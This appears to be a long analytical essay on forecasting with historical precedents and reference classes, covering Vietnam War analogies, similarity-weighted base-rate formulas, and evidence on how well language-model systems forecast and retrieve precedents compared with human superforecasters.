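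The argument continued at the White House on 21 July, according to the Office of the Historian's *Notes of Meeting*. Ball asked whether the Viet Cong might avoid large battles, as they had against the French. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that constant pressure would force them to fight somewhere. Ball then showed Johnson a chart relating casualties in Korea to public support for that war, and predicted a long conflict that the United States could not win. Henry Cabot Lodge, soon to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared staying out to "our indolence at Munich". When Johnson asked whether leaving Vietnam would be like leaving Korea, one of the two Bundy brothers in the room said it was "not analogous", because Korea had a settled status quo.

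Johnson also asked what would stop North Vietnam from matching his reinforcements. Wheeler put the chance that the North would send more troops at 50-50 and thought it would be foolhardy for it to commit a quarter of its army. Johnson approved the build-up within days. North Vietnam did send many more troops, American forces left in 1973 without winning, and Saigon fell two years later.

Ball used the Korean War to predict how Americans would react to casualties in Vietnam. It was a reasonable guide to that, but a poor one to whether American troops could secure South Vietnam. American Diplomacy's *From the Korean to the Vietnam Wars* (2011) argues that major communist powers directed the Korean conflict, whereas the one in Vietnam had local roots, so stopping an invading army would not have ended it. How similar a precedent is to a target case therefore depends on which outcome the forecaster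 wants to predict.

Khong argues that leaders used the analogies to think through the decision, not merely to justify one they had already made. Duffy (2003), in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions*, objects that Khong puts too much emphasis on individual decision makers and too little on the structures within which they acted. If Duffy is right, better precedents might not have changed the decision.

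Hindsight complicates all such histories, because a precedent is easy to call superficial once it has misled someone. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) describes how memories of the 1918 influenza pandemic influenced American health officials in 1976. They began a mass vaccination campaign against swine flu, and the expected pandemic never came. That does not prove that they used the precedent badly, since a 10% chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 might have justified the campaign, and a single outcome can't show whether such an estimate was reasonable.

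### A check on tempting analogies

May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt proposed a remedy in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, which *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises. Decision makers list what they know about the situation, what is unclear and what they are presuming. When someone offers an analogy, they list how it resembles the present case and how it differs. May advised a group to keep talking if it could not name at least three of each. Neustadt and May also recommended putting odds on expected outcomes and asking what new evidence would change a current presumption ("Alexander's question").

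Their main example of good practice is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined the ones they used. Comparing a surprise air strike on Cuba to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor helped persuade Kennedy not to order the strike. The advisers dropped less useful parallels with the 1956 Suez crisis and the Berlin blockade.

This is one success, chosen by people who knew how it ended. Bundy's memo also shows a weakness in the check. He listed far more than three differences between France and the United States, but listing differences doesn't show which of them affect the outcome. Alexander's question would probably have been more useful in 1965. If the presumption was that 100,000 more soldiers would stabilise the war, the evidence to watch for was North Vietnam sending a similar number.

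### The reference class problem

Someone who avoids superficial precedents still has to decide which cases belong in the reference class. In *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2009) imagine a patient, Mary, who asks how likely an operation is to succeed. Her doctor could count every past patient, only those who share her age, weight or blood pressure, or only those treated at her hospital. Each choice can give a different success rate, and no past patient is exactly like Mary. Every case to be forecast belongs to many classes with different base rates, and nothing in the case itself determines which class is right.

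*Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (someone with a top record in forecasting tournaments), discusses which reference class to use when predicting how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un will live. The obvious class is North Korean men, whose life expectancy is 68. Another is his close family, in which his brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Perhaps the best class is dictators of small nuclear states who saw Libya's Muammar Gaddafi give up his weapons programme and later die in an uprising, but Kim is its only member.

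Devanesan (2023) argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that treating a probability as only a degree of belief does not avoid the reference class problem, because anyone forming the belief still has to decide which objective considerations should determine it.

A more practical reply is to use several classes and combine their base rates. The essay on outside views recommends this, and it protects a forecaster from one bad choice of class. But as one reader of the essay commented, a plain average can be worse than a selective one, because some classes are barely relevant and others largely repeat each other. Forecasters also can't list every possible class, and the ones that come to mind are subject to the retrieval errors that Gick and Holyoak found.

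Other forecasters prefer reference classes defined by what causes the outcome. The essay gives the example of forecasting Tesla's share price when it stood at $1,800. The price had been between $200 and $1,000 for about 90% of the previous year, which was no help in forecasting it. If share prices are modeled as moving randomly, the relevant record is the size of past swings, and option prices show how large traders expect future swings to be. In tournaments, the essay's author forecast asset prices from options and easily beat forecasters who had built their own models from historical data.

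Politics has no equivalent of an options market. Forecasters often disagree about the causes themselves, as Ball and Bundy did in 1965. The same essay acknowledges that the right reference class for Covid-19 became clear only in retrospect.

The third reply is to test classes on past cases and keep those that would have predicted them best. This works well when there are many cases. If two hospitals' methods give different probabilities for thousands of patients, the outcomes will show that at least one method is wrong. A forecaster asking whether Congress will pass an AI law has only a handful of precedents and one target case, so a test can't help much in choosing between classes.

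### Weighing by similarity

Choosing a reference class amounts to giving every past case a weight of either one or zero. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, economists who developed a theory of how people reason from past cases, allow any weight in between:

$$p = \frac{\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

Here *p* is the probability of the outcome in the target case, and *i* numbers the precedents. The similarity of precedent *i* to the target case is *sᵢ*, which is zero or greater. The result *yᵢ* is 1 if the outcome occurred in that precedent and 0 otherwise. Σ means adding up over all the precedents. If every similarity is equal, the formula gives the ordinary base rate. If exact matches get 1 and everything else gets 0, it gives the base rate of the narrowest class. The 45% forecast for the AI law came from this formula, with ratings out of ten as the similarities.

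Suppose a forecaster has five precedents:

| Precedent | Similarity *s* | Outcome *y* | *s* × *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2 | 1.3 |

The weighted forecast is 1.3/2.4, or 0.54, compared with 2/5, or 0.40, if all five precedents count equally. If the forecaster misses A, the closest precedent, the forecast falls by 23 percentage points to 0.5/1.6, or 0.31. Finding A but rating its similarity 0.6 instead of 0.8 would lower the forecast by only 4 points, to 0.50. In small sets like this, missing a close precedent can do much more damage than misjudging its similarity.

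The formula has a mathematical justification. Suppose two doctors reason in the same way but have treated different patients, and both think an operation is more likely to succeed than to fail. Pooling their records should not lead them to expect failure. In *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005) make this idea precise by assuming that beliefs based on two sets of cases together must be an average of the beliefs based on each set alone. They prove that anyone who satisfies this condition must be taking a similarity-weighted average. Their proof needs at least three possible outcomes, and a separate one covers yes-or-no questions.

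The condition is unreasonable when the cases show a trend. Gilboa and colleagues imagine an outcome that occurs 10% of the time when some feature has the value 1, 20% when it is 2, 30% when it is 3 and 40% when it is 4. Most people would forecast 50% for a value of 5, but a weighted average can never exceed 40%. Similarly, if Congress is becoming steadily more willing to regulate technology, the formula will not capture that trend, and the forecaster has to allow for it in the adjustment step.

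The similarities can be estimated from data. In Gilboa and colleagues' method, each case is a list of measured features, and each feature has an importance weight. These weights determine a distance *d* between any two cases, and the similarity is *e*⁻ᵈ, which is 1 for identical cases and about 0.37 at a distance of 1. A computer then finds the weights that minimize the total squared error when it predicts each past case from all the others. The Brier score averages the same squared error. With thousands of medical records, this method gives Mary a probability that does not depend on her doctor's opinion.

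The method is nearly useless with five precedents, because five outcomes are too few to show which features matter. Forecasts of rare political events therefore depend on someone's judgment of how similar each precedent is. In Green and Armstrong's test, experts made these judgments, but a rule that used only the top-rated precedent did better than rules that used every precedent.

### When there are few precedents

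A forecast of 0.54 from five loosely similar cases is fragile. Forecasters can steady it by adding a broad base rate to the formula as if it were extra evidence:

$$p = \frac{mb + \sum_i s_i y_i}{m + \sum_i s_i}$$

Here *b* is the base rate in a large, loosely related class, and *m* is the weight given to that base rate, on the same scale as similarity. If *b* is 0.2 and *m* is 2, the forecast becomes (0.4 + 1.3)/4.4, or about 0.39. Laplace's rule of succession is the special case in which every precedent has a similarity of 1, *b* is 0.5 and *m* is 2.

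The base rate makes the forecast depend less on any one precedent. With it, removing A lowers the forecast from 0.39 to 0.25, a drop of 14 points instead of 23. Like Laplace's rule, it also keeps the forecast above zero when every precedent ended in no, in this case at 0.4/4.4, or 9%. But it moves the forecast the wrong way when the precedents are good and the broad class is misleading. This effect shrinks as precedents accumulate. With ten times as many in the same proportions, the forecast would be 0.52, close to the 0.54 from the precedents alone.

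The value of *m* has to suit the scale of the ratings. Someone who rated the same five cases 8, 6, 5, 3 and 2 out of ten, but left *m* at 2, would also get 0.52. On that scale, *m* should be 20. Ideally, a forecaster would choose the value of *m* that would have given the best Brier score on earlier questions.

### When precedents are not independent

Five precedents that share a cause provide less evidence than five independent ones. Statisticians measure this with an effective number of cases, which is *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) for *n* cases when the outcomes of any two have a correlation of *ρ*. With a correlation of 0.5, five cases are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to slightly fewer than two.

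In the simple formula, reducing every similarity by the same proportion doesn't change the forecast, but it does once the formula includes a base rate. If the five precedents in the table should count for only a third of their number, cutting each similarity to a third of its value lowers the forecast from 0.39 to 0.30, because the base rate then outweighs the precedents by more.

When only some of the precedents overlap, the balance between yes and no can change as well. In the AI law example, the three cases in which Congress restricted a technology through a spending bill all concerned human embryos, so one political dispute may explain all three. If a forecaster counts them as a single precedent and keeps only the highest of their ratings, 4, the forecast drops from 45% to 4/15, or 27%. That may be too large a reduction, because the bills on in vitro fertilisation belonged to much the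 same dispute but ended differently, so the cases are not complete duplicates. A sensible forecast lies between 27% and 45%.

Gilboa and colleagues consider a harder form of dependence, in which one case changes the next. They imagine an investor estimating the chance of another war in the Middle East. Past wars there influence future ones, because governments learn from them and gain or lose territory, so the wars are not repeated draws from a fixed probability. They know of no method that gives a convincing objective probability in such cases. The Korean War influenced the Vietnam War in this way, since it was one of the reasons American officials thought they could win in Vietnam.

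### What a retriever and a weigher must get right

Someone who retrieves precedents, whether a person or a language model, has to:

- search by the causes of the outcome, including in fields that share no vocabulary with the target case;
- find the closest precedents, because missing one can change the forecast more than any error in the ratings;
- look for cases that ended each way, not only those that support the expected answer.

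Someone who weighs them has to:

- rate similarity for the particular outcome being forecast, on a consistent scale;
- discount precedents that share a cause;
- rely more on a broad base rate when the precedents are few or poor.

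## How accurate are language models as forecasters now?

On short-range questions with a yes-or-no or numerical answer, the best language-model systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. People had a clear lead in both of the main live tests until recently, but by the summer of 2026 the gap was too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still tend to beat individual bots, and it is doubtful that any system reliably forecasts better than the market prices it can see. The systems do much worse when they have to name the outcome themselves.

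### ForecastBench

ForecastBench is a live test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. It uses two kinds of question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026). *Dataset questions* come from templates filled in with regularly updated data, such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of violent events. *Market questions* come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket, where people bet money on outcomes, and Metaculus, where they compete to forecast accurately. Each round has 250 questions of each kind. Epoch AI points out that contamination cannot inflate the scores because the test is live. Several earlier claims that models had caught up with people came from backtests, where contamination can inflate scores.

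Entrants answer different questions in different rounds, so a raw Brier score would favour anyone who got easy ones. ForecastBench therefore subtracts a measure of each question's difficulty from the Brier score. For a market question, this is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price is 90%, a forecaster says 95%, and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.01 and the forecaster's is 0.0025, so the adjusted score is −0.0075. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market, and anyone who submits the market price scores zero. Dataset questions have no price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

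The published scores use the Brier Index, on which higher is better. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the scoring code, explains how ForecastBench calculates the superforecasters' score on market questions. Their Brier score on 57 resolved questions was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so subtracting the market's score gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. ForecastBench then adds back the market's average error over the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, to get 0.0596. The resulting Brier Index is 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6.

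In July 2026 the institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent news, filters the results and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute calculated that if each system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time for Cassi's system, 15% and 16% of the time for two entries from xAI, and 14% of the time for one from Google DeepMind. These probabilities are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but a figure of 14% does little to demonstrate it.

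Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected at once, pointing out in *Not So Fast* (2026) that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024. The benchmark therefore compares systems that improve every few months with one old set of human forecasts. The 39 superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, although they normally rely on both discussion and updating. Earlier trials found that teams forecast better than individuals.

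The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged that its comparison becomes less reliable over time and announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. No results from that round seem to have appeared by early December.

For now, the comparison between people in 2024 and systems in 2026 depends on the difficulty adjustment, which measures each group against the markets of its own year. This assumes that markets have stayed equally hard to beat. The adjustment understates how good current systems are if traders now use AI and prices have become more accurate, and overstates it if the newer questions attract fewer informed traders. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

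Brier Index scores from different dates are hard to compare. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI entrant on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6. The superforecasters had made no new forecasts, but their index fell because newer questions were harder for the market, which raised the average error that ForecastBench adds back to every score. ForecastBench adds the same amount for every entrant on a given day, so this change cannot explain why the order reversed. Working backwards from the April figures, the best AI entrant then had an adjusted score of about +0.002, slightly worse than the market. Cassi's system had −0.022 in August, so the best AI score did improve.

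### Professionals against bots

Metaculus recruits people for each tournament, so its human baseline is not out of date. In the Spring 2026 season, 173 bots competed on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals had not answered. On yes-or-no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

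The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to whatever actually happened. For a yes-or-no question it is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

If the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or about −13, if it happens and 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or about +41, if it doesn't. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

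| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not significantly different from zero (p = 0.935) |

If every question were yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did (0.65 instead of 0.80, for example). A score of −0.26 would mean about 0.3% less. Wilson (2026) found in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the change between the last two seasons was too small to count as progress (p = 0.784), so nearly all the improvement came between the middle of 2025 and the start of 2026.

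The confidence interval also shrank to less than half its width between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, although the number of shared questions barely changed (93 and 99). The two teams now give similar answers on individual questions, as well as similar averages. Some of this similarity may come from human forecasters using AI. De Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis.

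Compared with bots, the professionals look stronger as individuals than as a team. In the spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. In the summer, four did, and professionals took six of the top ten places. Rankings of individuals are noisier than team comparisons, because among many entrants a few will place too high or too low by luck. But combining forecasts also cancels out some individual errors, and bots seem to need this. In the spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots doesn't help, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. When people say that AI has matched the professionals at Metaculus, they mean the combined forecast of ten selected bots.

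Those systems also use scaffolding, software that guides a model through its research. Metaculus runs its own simpler bots, which combine a standard model with a news search and one fixed prompt. One of them won the tournament in Q1 2025, but none reached the top ten in Spring 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models.

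In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and AI, bots also held five of the top ten places, including first, on 20 August 2026. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close. De Neufville still treats such tournaments as exhibition matches, because the same people and bots do not compete on every question.

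### Can any system beat the market price?

On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants see the platform's price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system could look like a good forecaster by copying that price. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

Dominus tested how much information entrants' forecasts add to the market price, using 527 sets of forecasts with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market, and none was significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters passed an uncorrected test, but with so many entrants, about two would be expected to pass by luck.

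Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi's system deserve the uncorrected test because other people had named them before the analysis. This argument is fair for the superforecasters, who were ForecastBench's human reference from the start, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it already led on many of the same questions.

The test is also harsher than it sounds, because it compares each entrant with the price on the day forecasts were due, by which time the price given in the question was ten days old. The newer price has a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084, so an entrant could improve on the price it was given and still fail. Dominus calculates that a forecaster who only copied the older price would score 70.9 on the index. About a quarter of the 273 leaderboard entries score higher than that. Superforecasters are 4.7 points above that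 score, and Cassi's system is 5.7 points above it.

Most of the measured skill of plain models on these questions comes from the price. The institute runs its own baseline models with and without it. They score 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it, which is still worse than copying the price. The superforecasters also had the price, and some of their written explanations refer to it.

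Other evidence suggests that people can add information to a market price more reliably than models can. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 rounds of ForecastBench and found that frontier models added almost nothing to the price, and that larger models did no better. Superforecasters contributed about ten times as much, but in only one round. A more recent comparison, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races*, included no AI system. On the eve of the November election, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 across 16 races, compared with 0.101 for Polymarket. These scores assume that the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska. If the Republican won, they would be 0.108 and 0.130. A national swing affects all 16 races, so the result is closer to one lucky or skilful call than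 to 16.

Some founders of AI forecasting companies say their systems make money on prediction markets, which would be the most direct evidence of an edge. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, met one who reported turning $35 into $2 million on the betting exchange Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes these accounts. But many people are trying this, and those who lose money are less likely to talk about it, so the reported successes may partly reflect luck.

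If a good market exists, it matters little that a language model fails to beat it, because an accurate forecast is useful whoever made it first. The failure matters more for questions that nobody is betting on. The Metaculus tournaments are somewhat reassuring about those questions, because the bots matched the professionals without seeing their forecasts, although a bot could still have found a related market price through search.

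### Accuracy by subject

Averages over hundreds of questions hide differences between kinds of question, and there is little evidence on those differences. In Spring 2026 the Metaculus bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 numerical questions, but lost by 2.51 points on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 points on nine multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns against relying much on such small samples. The results do fit other research, which has found that models do better when an outcome follows from measurable quantities than when it depends on what a few people decide.

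*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the war that began when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. The researchers wrote 42 questions about 11 moments in the first week or so of the crisis. The models received up to about 120,000 tokens (word fragments) of news published before each moment and gave a probability for each question. The score is one minus the average gap between the probability and the outcome, so always answering 50% scores 0.50.

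| Subject | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic effects, such as gas shortages | 9 | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation to new countries or weapons | 13 | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 |

The researchers conclude that models trace economic consequences more reliably than they read political intentions. This is plausible, but the scores support it only modestly. Within the political group, models averaged 0.76 on questions about Iran's new leader and 0.61 on questions about an Iranian apology to its neighbours, a larger difference than the one between subject groups. Some economic questions were also easy, such as whether attacks on oil tankers could make oil prices volatile.

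The scoring rule is also a problem because, unlike the Brier score, it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that an event is 80% likely expects an error of 0.32 if they say so, but only 0.20 if they claim certainty. The researchers also picked the 11 moments after seeing which ones had mattered, so hindsight influenced the choice of questions even though the models had no access to the outcomes.

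*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (Nemkova, Lingareddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4 and Llama-2 could forecast whether the next month would bring escalation, de-escalation, stable conflict or peace in five countries between 2020 and 2024. Using only what it had learned in training, GPT-4 was right 75% of the time for Sudan and 17% of the time for Somalia. The other published measures for Sudan are exactly what a model would get by choosing the most common outcome every month, so the 75% is no evidence that GPT-4 could tell one month from another. Adding recent news and casualty counts roughly halved GPT-4's average error in predicting deaths in Israel and Iran, but it did not make the choice of label more accurate in any of the five countries. Both models are now very old, and they may have learned some of the outcomes in training, so the study is little evidence of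 what current systems can do.

Open-ended questions are harder still, because the forecaster has to think of the possible outcomes as well as weigh them. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) backtested language-model agents on 330 such questions about events after the models' training cutoffs. It built the questions from Al Jazeera articles, such as who would be sworn in as Nepal's next prime minister. About half concerned international politics or war, and 23% concerned sport. Agents moved through January to March 2026 one simulated day at a time and searched a stored archive of news up to that day. They could name up to five outcomes per question, with a probability for each.

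In FutureSim, the best agent, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, ranked the right answer first 25% of the time. FutureSim's version of the Brier score gives 1 for a confident correct answer, 0 for making no forecast and −1 for a confident wrong one. Several agents scored below zero, which is worse than if they had made no forecasts. In 27% of the cases where GPT 5.5's final answer was wrong, it had given that answer a probability of at least 50%.

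These figures are not comparable with those for yes-or-no questions, where a coin toss is right half the time. Goel and colleagues also deliberately made the set harder by removing questions that models could answer confidently from news up to June 2025. There is no human score to compare with. Newer models would probably do better.

FutureSim shows more about where the difficulty lies. GPT 5.5 reached 31% accuracy when the researchers asked it each question separately on the day before it resolved, so it had not made good use of the available news in the full simulation. A single search using the question's title gave only half that accuracy. In another experiment, every agent started from the weakest agent's forecasts. None recovered enough to reach a score of zero, despite feedback showing that their forecasts were doing badly. An agent that starts from a poor precedent might also fail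 to recover.

The researchers could also compare GPT 5.5 with Polymarket on a few questions. The model was more accurate than the market on the Super Bowl and a presidential runoff in Portugal, but much less accurate on the Grammy awards and a British by-election.

Models have also struggled with conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The institute's researchers expect gradual improvement and think models are still behind the top superforecasters.

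### Counting cases and choosing precedents

A system could do well on much of ForecastBench without choosing a historical precedent. Half of the overall score comes from dataset questions, such as whether a share price will be higher in 30 days than it is today. A sensible forecaster would count how often the price rose over past 30-day periods, and might adjust for recent volatility. The wording of the question already determines the reference class, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which of the hundreds of past periods is the best guide. The Forecasting Research Institute says that models may have an advantage on dataset questions because these involve looking up data and establishing base rates.

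Market questions tend to require more judgment than dataset questions, but not all of them do. Good Judgment argues that some are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus found that half of market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the platform's users already consider the outcome nearly certain. On the rest, the price reflects the crowd's judgment of which precedents matter, and an entrant can use that price without knowing what the precedents are.

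The Metaculus questions resolve within a few months, and over a few months most things stay as they are. The prompt for Metaculus's own bots relies on this by telling the model to put extra weight on the status quo. It also tells the model to consider how much time is left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome might come about, but it doesn't ask for any past cases.

De Neufville thinks subjective judgment is a smaller part of forecasting than it once seemed, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. An agent can do in half an hour what would take de Neufville a week, and can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies. If that is right, models may need less skill with analogies than people do. But the argument works only where there are enough cases to count. There are five biomedical precedents for the AI law, and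 the forecast ran from 45% to 75% depending on how similar recombinant DNA and germ-line editing were judged to be.

The Iran war provides one example of models assessing whether a historical precedent still applied. In June 2025 the United States and Israel struck Iran, Iran responded weakly, and the fighting ended after 12 days. This was the obvious precedent for a short war when new strikes began in February 2026, but Li, Li and Zhou report that several models rejected it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 argued that Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and no longer feared total war, so the reason for their earlier restraint was gone. This is the right kind of structural argument, and the war did spread. But it is only one case, and the models might have taken the argument from one of the more than a hundred news articles they had read. Before the strikes, the same models had all forecast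 a fairly quick diplomatic settlement.

ForecastBench and Metaculus score only the final probability, so a system that found the closest precedent and one that assumed nothing would change get the same score if both forecast 10%. A direct test of how well a model uses historical analogies would change the precedents it has while keeping the question the same, then check whether its probability moves by the right amount.

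## Can language models find relevant precedents?

Language models readily suggest plausible precedents for an event, but they are less good at leaving out ones that only look relevant. Search tools do little to correct this, because they also favour cases that share a topic with the event. The most direct evidence comes from two studies of models that are now several generations old. The studies assessed whether the analogies were good matches, but not whether they would have helped anyone predict an outcome.

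### Finding analogies for 180 events

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Past Meets Present*, gave language models the name and description of an event and asked for a similar one from history. Twenty of the events have a famous counterpart, such as the 1918 influenza pandemic for Covid-19. The other 160 have no standard answer. The researchers chose them from 658 events listed on the Google Arts and Culture website, taking 50 each on war, politics, and culture and society, and 10 on the economy. They added this larger set because a model may have read the famous comparisons in training and could simply repeat them.

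The main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026. To score an answer, GPT-4 summarised both events under four headings (topic, background, process and result) and rated from 1 to 4 how alike they were under each. Software then measured how many words the two summaries shared. The score rewards high ratings and penalises shared words:

$$\text{score} = \sum_d w_d \, A_d \, \max(0.35 - L_d,\ 0)$$

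Here *d* runs over the four headings and *A* is GPT-4's rating. *L* is the number of words the two summaries share, divided by the number of distinct words across both, ignoring words such as "the". The weight *w* is 0.5 for topic, 1 for background, and 2 each for process and result. The highest possible score is 7.7.

Li and colleagues penalise shared words because they want analogies that rest on common ideas instead of the same people and places. That suits someone looking for an illuminating comparison better than it suits a forecaster. For example, the topic summaries "Congress debates AI safety bill" and "Congress debates toy safety bill" share four of their six distinct words, so *L* is 0.67 and the topic adds nothing to the score. Yet an earlier safety bill in the same legislature might be an excellent precedent.

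The researchers chose the weights and the 0.35 threshold to best match human judgment. Three annotators ranked 80 analogies, four for each famous event, and the best version of the formula had a rank correlation of 0.73 with their rankings. This is fairly good agreement, but it would probably be lower on new analogies, because the researchers used the same 80 to choose the settings and to measure the agreement.

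They compared six ways of finding an analogy. Two retrieve an event from the fixed list, and four let the model propose any event it knows. These are the average scores on the 160 events without a standard answer:

| Method | How it works | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest match | Software picks the event on the list with the most similar description | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Choice from ten | The model picks from the ten nearest matches | 3.21 | 3.60 |
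| Simple generation | The model names an event | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| Checked generation | The model proposes ten events, software looks them up on Wikipedia, and the model picks one | 3.65 | 3.77 |
| Generation from summaries | The same, with every event summarised under the four headings | 3.83 | 3.90 |
| Self-reflection | The model proposes five events from summaries, and a second module accepts one or asks for a new set | 3.93 | 3.91 |

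The first row is identical for both models because that method uses no language model to choose.

Li and colleagues conclude that generating analogies works much better than retrieving them, since no fixed list can cover all of history. The table supports this only for the more elaborate methods. Simple generation beat the nearest match by 0.05 for GPT-3.5 and 0.09 for Llama. GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's suggestions as less similar to the target than the nearest matches under all four headings (2.63 against 2.97 for process, for example). The suggestions scored higher overall only because they shared fewer words with the target.

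GPT-3.5 and Llama also did worse when they chose from the ten nearest matches than when software took the nearest one. The same happened on the famous events, where the score fell from 3.67 to 3.41 for GPT-3.5 and 3.38 for Llama. The researchers suspect that the long descriptions made it hard for the models to choose. Shortening each event to four headings improved on checked generation for both models, which fits that explanation. Describing a case by its background, process and result seems to help a model compare it with others.

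### Invented and stereotyped analogies

A model that generates precedents from memory can make them up. Checking each one on Wikipedia catches events that never happened, but it doesn't show that the model has understood a real event correctly.

The second problem is what Li and colleagues call stereotyping, or choosing events that involve the same countries or people as the target instead of the same central idea. They measured it by the word overlap between a target and its proposed analogies. The self-reflection method had the least overlap of the generation methods they compared, and the overlap fell further over successive rounds.

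Annotators from a university history department also ranked the four generation methods based on GPT-3.5's answers, and put self-reflection first. Simple generation did well on the famous events and badly on the others, as one would expect if the model had memorised the famous comparisons.

Reflection probably contributed little, however. The second module requested new candidates for only about one event in ten and otherwise accepted one from the first set. Forcing the system to reflect before answering also brought no consistent benefit. It scored 3.93 with no forced rounds, 4.03 with two, 3.85 with five and 3.94 with ten. Much of the gain over simple generation must therefore come from other parts of the design, such as the summaries. A forecaster who copies this method probably can't rely on a model to catch many of its own bad precedents.

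Another experiment measured how well models proposed candidates separately from how well they chose among them. Every model tested, from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4, proposed sets of events that were better than random picks from the list. The stronger models' advantage was mostly in choosing from their own sets, where Llama 2 7B hardly improved on a random choice.

### The description decides the precedent

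The way someone describes the target case can change which precedents a model finds. Li and colleagues wrote two accounts of each controversial event, from opposing viewpoints, and gave each account to the self-reflection system. It chose the storming of the Bastille when given an account sympathetic to the crowd that entered the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and the Reichstag fire of 1933 when given a critical one. It compared the toppling of statues in 2020 with the civil rights movement in one version, and with iconoclasm and China's Cultural Revolution in the other. But it compared Edward Snowden's leaks of intelligence documents with the Pentagon Papers case both times.

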